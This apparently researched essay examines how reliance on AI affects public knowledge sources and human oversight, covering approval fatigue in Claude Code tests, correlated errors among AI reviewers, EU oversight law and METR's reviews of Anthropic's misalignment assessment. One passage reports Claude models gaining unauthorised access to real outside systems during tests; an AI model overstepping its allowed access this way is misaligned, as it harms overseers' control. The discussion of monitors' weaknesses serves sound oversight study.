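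An easy question can still be new, such as a beginner's question about software released last week, which no existing answer covers. Han and colleagues come closer to measuring newness when they compare topics that were common on the site before ChatGPT with topics that were rare. The rare topics gained share. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, went from 0.008% of the total to 0.15%. People still bring new subjects to the site, but the number of questions about them may not have risen, even though their share did.

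*AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company reports that 64% of the developers in its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions. It says developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. Some of the remaining users may well do so, but the site receives far fewer advanced questions than it did. The company adds that its answers still reach people through AI systems trained on them. Old answers do, but they don't help with software that has changed since they were written.

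So far, there is little sign that the missing questions have made AI worse at programming. Models improved greatly while Stack Overflow emptied, helped by other sources such as documentation, published code and the results of running programs. The loss to other people is clearer. As KIberblick points out, Stack Overflow answers were dated, and the comments below often warned that an answer no longer worked in a newer version, which made outdated answers easier to spot. A solution found in a private chat usually stays there, so the next person with the same problem has to ask again.

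### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but the evidence that it has lost editors for the same reason is much weaker.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, reasoned that people would stop visiting an article if they could get much the same information from ChatGPT. They used GPT-3.5 to generate an article under the title of each of 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia articles, and measured how similar the two texts were. They compared the more similar half of the articles with the less similar half in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

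Among articles up to six months old, those similar to ChatGPT's version did worse than the others by about 29,000 views a month. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. Articles older than ten months showed no clear effect on edits.

However, views and edits of the similar articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mainly because activity on the dissimilar articles rose. ChatGPT may have kept activity on the similar articles from rising too, but the two groups also differ in subject. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later events would tend to count as dissimilar, and a busy year for news could have produced part of the gap.

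AI summaries in search results provide a cleaner comparison. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers above the links in its search results in the United States, but not yet in Germany or France. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. After the change, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English versions and 10.8% for the German ones, a relative loss of about 5.5% for English (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). Relative to the French versions, the loss was 4.8%.

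Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this equals about 100 million lost visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all of the loss came from American readers, it would be 12% to 14% of their visits. The method removes anything that affected all the languages, such as the season or the general spread of chatbots, so it measures only the effect of Google's summaries. AI's total effect on readership could be larger.

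The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from the year before, according to Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation fears fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible, since many editors start out as readers who notice a mistake, but any such loss would take time to appear.

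The longest record, almost 25 years of editing on English Wikipedia, shows no clear break when ChatGPT arrived. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. By their figures, monthly edits to articles have fallen by 55% since a peak around 2007, and the number of active editors by 69%, so most of the decline cannot be due to chatbots. After ChatGPT's release, editing of policy pages dropped by 22% relative to editing of articles, but its longer trend did not change. Because the study used article editing as the baseline, it could not have detected a fall that affected articles and policy pages equally.

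Recruitment looks worse than editing. In the personal essay *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that new registrations across Wikimedia projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37%. Committed volunteers now do more of the work. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and thinks the main cause is that younger people scroll through short items instead of searching for articles.

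Edit counts may also hide a change in who does the writing, since an editor who pastes in a chatbot's summary adds an edit without adding anything a person found out. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI-generated text makes up a growing share of new Wikipedia articles. Reeves and colleagues note that English Wikipedia's editors decided to block such text in March 2026.

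### Are ideas becoming more alike?

A population's knowledge can become less varied even if people contribute as much as ever. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans looked for this in 41 million natural science papers. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research.

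One likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers to the same well-studied problems. Scientists who take up AI may also differ in ambition or resources, which would explain some of their success. Most of the papers used machine learning to analyse data and came out before chatbots existed, so the finding is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot what to study. The 5% narrowing is also modest, and scientists could be covering fewer topics because some have become more productive.

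In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for narrowing in the range of concepts in chatbot conversations. They used about 840,000 conversations from WildChat, a website through which 167,000 people used OpenAI's models over a year. A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

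Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions feed people's recent ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster at each switch, or rise more slowly. The trend turned downward at all three switches. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

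Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data, and three dates is a small sample. Messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to what people believe. Someone who finds that a chatbot is good at one task may use it mostly for that, and so mention fewer subjects without having fewer ideas.

#### How a feedback loop could fix a mistake in place

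The paper also models mathematically how narrowing could turn into shared error. Each person combines their own observations of an unknown quantity with the AI's estimate. The AI's next estimate combines everyone's updated views. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, as the radiologists did, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions.

Let λ₁ be the weight of each person's view in the AI's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's estimate. With *n* people, one trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies the weight of an old opinion by *n*λ₁λ₂. If this number is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new observations can correct them, and everyone becomes increasingly sure of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

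The low threshold depends on how the AI pools opinions. In this example, its confidence grows with the number of people it learns from, as though each person had contributed separate evidence. If it took an average, λ₁ would be 1/*n* and the number would be λ₂. The population would then get stuck only if people trusted the AI more than their own judgment. The model also leaves out any evidence the AI gathers itself.

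### What workers and parents report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week, and they described 936 tasks they had done with it. They reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically where they had more confidence in themselves. Many said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

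These self-reports are weak evidence that respondents' judgment has declined. Respondents compared the effort they remembered making with the effort they imagined they would have made without AI, and no one tested what they could do. People can also miss such effects, as the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did.

Task difficulty could also explain the link between confidence and effort. When a task is easy, people may both trust the AI and think less, and in that case thinking less is reasonable. A survey taken once cannot show whether the same workers thought more critically before they had AI.

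A more recent experiment provides better evidence about why people might keep using AI despite such worries. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer, so parents had a reason to answer honestly. All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. A random half also read that students in the Turkish experiment did worse once they no longer had the AI.

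Parents who read the warning now expected AI to harm students' skills on average, while the others still expected a benefit. But the warning had almost no effect on how much parents would pay. The share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI rose from 44% to 57%.

Other children's use affected the parents' choices much more. They offered over 60% more if 80% of teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. In a follow-up, a majority said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. Learning that more teenagers used AI did not improve parents' opinion of the product or reduce their support for a ban, so they probably weren't treating its popularity as a sign of quality.

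The results fit a situation in which each parent gains by giving their child AI, whatever other parents do, although many would prefer that no parent did. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation: parents give up nothing by favouring a ban in a survey, so a warning may shift that answer more easily than it shifts an offer of real money. The warning reduced what parents would pay somewhat more in a second experiment, which did not mention AI's benefits, than in the first.

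The parents' problem resembles the learning externality, but parents worry that their child will fall behind other children. In Rogers' model, people lose because others stop supplying knowledge they could copy. Someone can recognise the first problem without having thought about the second.

### Knowledge that people did not have before

The records so far show that people are contributing less to public knowledge, and its range may have narrowed somewhat. Over the same period, AI systems have added knowledge that no person could have given them.

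On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

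In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a computer science problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total length or cost, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

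Hurricane forecasts have improved too. In the first part of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts (Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, September 2026). These forecasts draw on measurements of the atmosphere, and within days everybody can see whether they were right.

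These cases contradict the assumption that AI only passes on what people have already found out. A new proof can come from reasoning that no one had done, and a forecast from patterns that no forecaster had noticed. The AI is then a learner in Rogers' sense, though it still depends on people to choose many of the problems and to maintain the satellites and weather stations.

AI can establish new facts more easily in mathematics and weather forecasting, because a computer can check many proofs and people can soon compare every forecast with the actual weather. It is harder for AI to establish, say, the long-term effects of a school reform, because the evidence takes years to collect and people disagree about how to interpret it.

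#### Go players who got better

People can also learn from what AI discovers. Programs have played the board game Go better than any human since about 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been after the program's preferred move.

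The quality of professionals' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became better. Players may not consult a program during official games, so the improvement was in unaided play.

There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but gradually improving training does not easily explain a sudden rise after decades of little change. A program also scored the moves, so players who memorised the openings it rated highly would score well even without understanding them. The better new moves suggest players did more than repeat old games, though they could have learned some of those moves from a program.

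This kind of learning is unusually likely in Go. Professionals compete without AI, so they have a strong reason to learn its discoveries themselves. The rules never change, so what they learn does not go out of date. Programs also rate every move immediately, which makes mistakes easy to find. A programmer who only needs working code has much less reason to study how the AI produced it.

#### More knowledge and fewer people who understand it

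A proof in a public archive adds to public knowledge even if hardly anyone can follow it. Reading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at one a day would take almost two years, and understanding them would take far longer. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody knows why it works. In response to this problem, a leading conference in theoretical computer science now requires authors to explain their papers on video.

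Le's equation for an AI's accuracy shows that an AI could remain accurate even if people lost the ability to find things out. In the earlier example, where 5% of facts change between one model and the next, the AI settled at 70% accuracy. If AI systems also found things out for themselves, always correctly, and their discoveries made up half of the text, the AI would be right about 90% of the time even if no person contributed anything new.

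In the model, asking now gives people an average payoff of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for finding out alone, so everyone asks. The population is better off than when everyone found things out alone, but everyone is wrong about the same tenth of the facts, and no one checks them independently any more.

In reality some people would keep learning out of curiosity or because their work requires it, as the Go players do. But the example shows why better forecasts and new theorems can't settle whether people are losing independent judgment. Forecasts can improve and new theorems can accumulate while fewer people are able to find errors in them.

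## Human oversight when the overseers rely on AI

Many AI safeguards depend on a person to find the system's errors. A doctor signs off on a system's reading of a scan, a programmer approves a command before an agent runs it, and a developer's staff review what a new model did during testing. Oversight means being able to notice when an AI system is wrong or misbehaving, and to correct or stop it. This becomes harder when the overseers get their own answers from AI.

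An overseer needs some information from outside the system, the skill to judge it, and the will and authority to object. None of these can replace another. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The analysts in its experiment had the skill and authority to decide, but many heard only the agent's side. A doctor who is out of practice may miss a growth on the scan in front of her, and a junior employee may see an error but lack the power to stop the work.

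### People who approve nearly everything

People tend to become less willing to object when they have to approve requests again and again. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which warns of "approval fatigue". The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless.

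To see how people respond to harmful commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to do programming tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. An automated classifier, which screens commands without asking the user, stopped 89% of them. These figures come from 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, which adds that testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests.

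The report also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They stopped only six, so they were less likely to stop a command if the classifier had missed it.

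The testers worked in a mock environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the gap is very large, and the company has since acted on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on most paid plans would use the classifier instead of asking the user each time.

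Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Someone may reject a plan because she wants something else, but she has at least considered it. This suggests asking people fewer questions, and ones they are likely to have a view on.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As an AI improves and its errors become rarer, its overseers may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

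### Eleven people and one advisor

A group whose members think for themselves can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six people are wrong at once.

If all eleven people instead copy one advisor who is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the group's falls from 92% to 90%, because eleven copies of an answer contain no more information than one. When the advisor is wrong, everyone makes the same error and nobody catches it.

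The table shows what happens in between, assuming that the advisor's errors are also unrelated to everyone else's.

| People who copy the advisor | Average person is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the advisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 74% | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 77% | 93% | 33% |
| 5 | 79% | 91% | 12% |
| 6 | 81% | 90% | 0% |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 0% |

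A little copying helps this group because the advisor deserves more weight than one ordinary member. Adding copiers beyond two or three makes the group worse, even though its average member keeps improving. The group does better than it does with two or three copiers, reaching 96%, if all eleven people answer on their own and then count the advisor's answer as two and a half extra votes.

A group that copies a good enough advisor is more accurate than one that votes independently. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, so are the people who copy it, while eleven people voting independently are right 92% of the time. Combining their independent votes with the advisor's answer, suitably weighted, raises accuracy only to 99.3%. That still removes about a quarter of the remaining errors, which could be worthwhile in a hospital or a nuclear plant, though probably not in a low-stakes task such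 as a film quiz.

Even this gain depends on people being right 70% of the time on the questions the advisor gets wrong. Those questions may be hard for everyone. The Claude Code testers, for example, did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed.

### How sensible people end up in a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how copying can take over a group even when everyone in it reasons well. In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what evidence they had.

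Suppose each person's own evidence is right 70% of the time, and the first two people follow theirs. If they agree, the third person should join them even if his evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person then can't infer his evidence from his choice, so she is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her.

The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start over. The cascade is therefore wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%, however many people join it. A majority vote of a thousand people who judged independently would almost never be wrong.

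An AI's answer can start a cascade immediately. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and each person's own evidence is right about 70% of the time. Someone whose evidence contradicts the AI should still think there is a 79% chance that the AI is right. Three people with independent contrary evidence would together have enough evidence to overrule it. But if each of them follows the AI without mentioning their doubts, none of them learns that the other two had doubts.

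#### When the best-informed people lose their audience

In Rogers' model, copying spreads because it saves effort. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) explains how a similar problem can arise even when learning for oneself takes no effort. It starts from an earlier model by Curty and Marsili, in which informed people look at the evidence and followers adopt the majority view of a random sample of others. Followers are more accurate at first because a sample combines several people's evidence. This attracts more followers, until most of them are sampling one another. Copying stops spreading only when nearly everyone follows and followers are no more accurate than informed people. By then almost everyone holds the same view, and sometimes that view is wrong.

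De Courson and colleagues then let followers choose whom to listen to by track record, which made things worse. Informed people have better records on average, but they make their mistakes independently, while followers make the same mistakes at the same time. Followers drop whoever has the worst recent record, so they often drop an informed person who was unlucky. In the simulations, informed people lost most of their audience, and followers' accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

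The informed people in those simulations were right only 52% of the time, so they were hard to tell from the rest. People with much better evidence would be easier to recognise. Still, an organisation that judges its reviewers by how rarely they are the only one to make a mistake would be using much the same rule.

The model's outcome improves when people also want an audience and listeners prefer original opinions. Some people then keep looking at the evidence in order to be heard, and everyone else benefits. This works only if informed people are right often enough and their desire for popularity is moderate. People also tend to give others' opinions too little weight, as the radiologists did with the AI's, so real cascades should be less complete than those in the models.

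### Whether it is wrong to defer

Everyone in a cascade makes a reasonable choice, yet the group ends up less informed than it could be. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) used a formal model of scientific inquiry to prove that a group can be irrational even when its members are rational, and vice versa. For instance, if every doctor prescribes whichever of two drugs currently looks better, each patient gets the treatment best supported by existing evidence, but nobody collects the evidence that might show the other drug to be superior.

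In *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016), Hazlett considers the charge that people who insist on making up their own minds are selfish or vain. He replies that their independence can be valuable to others. On this view, someone may help her community by working a question out herself, even if she would have been more likely to be right by asking an expert.

Defenders of deference can answer that a patient wants the diagnosis most likely to be correct, even if it adds nothing to the variety of medical opinion. In *When Experts Agree* (2006), Coady also argues that agreement can count as evidence even among people who are not independent, because someone who follows an expert may have chosen that expert with good judgment. Coady's argument is weaker for AI if people use whichever system their employer or phone provides.

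*The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (Dellsén, 2020) proposes a division of labour in which experts reach their own conclusions and everyone else can defer to them. The experts' independence makes their combined testimony more reliable for the people who depend on it. With AI, this works only if the experts do not all consult the same system.

Much of the conflict disappears if people keep the opinion they report separate from the one they act on. A radiologist can write down her own reading before looking at the AI's, then treat the patient according to the best combination of the two. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital has a record of where the two readings differ. The group of eleven reached 96% this way. It takes extra time, though, and the record is useful only as long as the radiologist can still read scans well.

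### When checking stops being worthwhile

In Le's model of a population that can ask an AI, people check its answers only if the effort of checking, *k*, is less than *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the effort of finding out for oneself. This limit is 0.21 when *c* = 0.3 but 0.09 when *c* = 0.9. Relying on AI can therefore stop people from checking if it makes it much harder for them to find things out themselves. This is an inference from the model, and no study has observed it.

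A moderate loss of skill would not have this effect by itself, because the limit rises to 0.25 at *c* = 0.5 before it falls. But someone who has lost skill probably finds checking harder too. Suppose *c* starts at 0.3 and *k* at 0.15, and both grow in proportion as skill fades. When both have grown by two thirds, *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.25, which equals the limit. If skill fades any further, checking is no longer worth the effort.

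Better AI can end checking as well. In Le's model, the AI's accuracy depends on what people write. If the AI instead has a fixed accuracy *a*, checking pays when

*k* < (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*),

because a check helps only when the AI is wrong, and the person must then spend *c* to find the right answer. With *c* = 0.3 and an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.007. Most users would be sensible not to check.

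Overseers are in a different position because much of the harm from a missed error falls on other people. Suppose a right answer is worth 50 times as much to everyone affected as it is to the overseer alone. A check is then worth making if it costs less than about 0.5, which is about seventy times what the overseer would spend for her own benefit. An organisation that wants such checks has to pay for them and find out whether its overseers make them.

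### Leaving the checking to experts or machines

Perhaps most people do not need to check AI as long as a few experts do. Even mediocre checkers can be effective as a group. If each of eleven experts has a 20% chance of catching a given error, about the rate at which people rejected wrong answers in the puzzle experiment, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them catches it. This works only if the experts' lapses are unrelated and the others listen to whoever objects. If AI does the work novices used to learn from, the profession also needs another way to train new experts.

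The quantity of material to review is a more immediate difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and found the fourth incident among them.

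Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years. Human experts can review random samples, but these will almost never include any of four incidents among 481 million transcripts, so the experts depend on an AI to select what they see.

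#### Checks that need no judgment

A computer can check some outputs, such as formal proofs and programs with tests. People still have to decide whether a theorem states what they wanted to know and whether the tests cover what matters. No comparable check exists for judgment calls, such as the analysts' choice between two defensible methods or a company's decision to release a model.

#### AI that checks AI

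AI systems can review far more than people can, and the classifier in Claude Code reviewed much better than the testers did. But an AI reviewer is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

Goel and colleagues measured the overlap between language models' mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one collection of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the more accurate models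 shared many even across developers.

In a hypothetical case, two models each answer about 10% of questions incorrectly. If their errors are unrelated and they pick among three wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions. If they instead both err on about 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the figure is 3%. Someone who relied on disagreement between the models to spot errors would miss about nine times as many in the second case.

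Both studies tested older models, so they cannot show how much today's models have in common. They suggest that adding a second model from another company is not enough. A reviewer can be more useful if it has different evidence, such as the result of running a program or the document an answer cites. People can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its test.

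### Laws that require a human

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under a separate article, organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

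These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that year that delayed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys. So there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

The experiments give reason for doubt, because people who can object may not do so. The Claude Code testers could read every command and refuse it with one click, yet most approved the dangerous one. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch 25% if they missed errors independently,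 and fewer if both tended to trust the system in the same cases.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot do what most of them require. He thinks the policies can also do harm by giving agencies false confidence in a faulty system and letting them avoid responsibility when it fails. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence, open to public review, that their form of oversight works.

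Anthropic's test is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and its results counted against asking a person to approve every command. A law requiring that approval would have made Claude Code's users less safe, at least against the dangers in that test. But an agency that relies on a classifier needs someone who can tell whether it still works, and Green's proposal would at least require the agency to name that person.

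### Authors who must explain their work

A profession can also require its members to show that they understand what they put their names to. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, adopted such rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee worried about a flood of submissions and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

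Authors may now submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names, and they must disclose substantial use of AI. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare slides, but a listed author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Reviewers may also use AI to support their own judgment, but not to replace it.

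Despite the limit on submissions, the public list shows 1,665 papers for STOC, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take around 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is possible, but most papers need several reviewers, so many reviewers will probably watch a video only when they are suspicious of a paper.

A video is a better test of understanding than a signature, because it is hard to explain a proof for half an hour without following it. But an author can learn to explain an AI's argument by asking the AI about it, and a fluent explanation does not show that she could have found an error in the argument. Reviewers would learn more by questioning authors directly, but it would take longer. The committee calls its rules experiments. It will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so nobody can yet compare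 accepted papers with and without AI-made results.

AI could also help with the extra reviewing. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects it to make reviews faster and better. But if authors and reviewers use the same model, it may miss a mistake in review that it also missed when writing the proof. Computer-checkable proofs would avoid this problem for correctness, leaving reviewers to judge whether a result is interesting.

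### Regular practice without AI

Organisations could preserve people's skills by making them do part of their work without AI. Nobody has tested the 20% share from Park and colleagues' simulations on working professionals, and the evidence for unaided practice is indirect, such as the Turkish students' results with the tutoring chatbot.

Practice helps oversight only if it trains people to notice errors. The pilots in the simulator study could still fly by hand but had more trouble noticing when something was wrong. Similarly, a programmer who writes simple code by hand once a week may stay good at writing code without getting better at finding subtle errors in an agent's work.

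Planting errors in an AI's output would let overseers practise that skill directly. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could add a few known mistakes to an AI's reports, with a safeguard that corrects them before they affect a patient. Errors would then be less rare, which should make them easier to spot, and the hospital could measure how many each overseer catches. People might learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real ones, so the hospital would need to vary the planted errors and compare the results with real mistakes discovered later.

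### Evaluators from outside

An outside evaluator can object without worrying about a manager inside the company. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Claude, the family of models being assessed, reviewed this assessment, and the report includes that review.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the company's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect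 a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could see.

The reasons behind the two "low risk" conclusions matter more than their agreement, because a conclusion based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, while one based on sound training and monitoring might still hold. People who only passed on the company's conclusion would have no way of knowing this.

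The review was less independent than it could have been. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made their own judgment, but any relevant fact that Anthropic had overlooked would have been missing from both assessments. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

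METR had much more access, including to extensive data that Anthropic has not made public, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models that speed up AI research, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. There are too few cases to tell how much the greater access changed METR's opinion.

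Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees.

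The ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public, so the objection about authority is more serious. METR can publish its disagreement, but it cannot delay a release or require better monitoring. Its reviews can also influence regulators, customers and the company's own staff if some of them read METR's reasons and can judge them. If they ask the AI that METR reviewed whether the review is right, they lose much of the benefit of an outside review.
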